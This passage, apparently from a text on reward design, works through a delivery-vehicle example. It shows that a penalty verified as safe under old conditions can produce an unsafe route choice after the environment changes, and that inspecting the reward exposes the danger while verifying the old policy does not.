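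The reward also helps predict what the controller will do when conditions change. Suppose the delivery vehicle passes verification with C = 1,000 because it always takes the long route. The operator then widens the passage beside the machine, which lowers the scrape probability on the short route from 0.01 to 0.0055, and the designer recomputes the policy. The short route now scores 10.5 against 10 for the long one, so the vehicle switches to it. Its scrape probability rises from 0 to 0.0055, above the limit, even though the short route is safer than before. The designer could have found this danger by checking the reward, but not by verifying the old policy. With a penalty C of at least 1,200, the vehicle would take the short route only if the scrape probability there were no more than 0.005.
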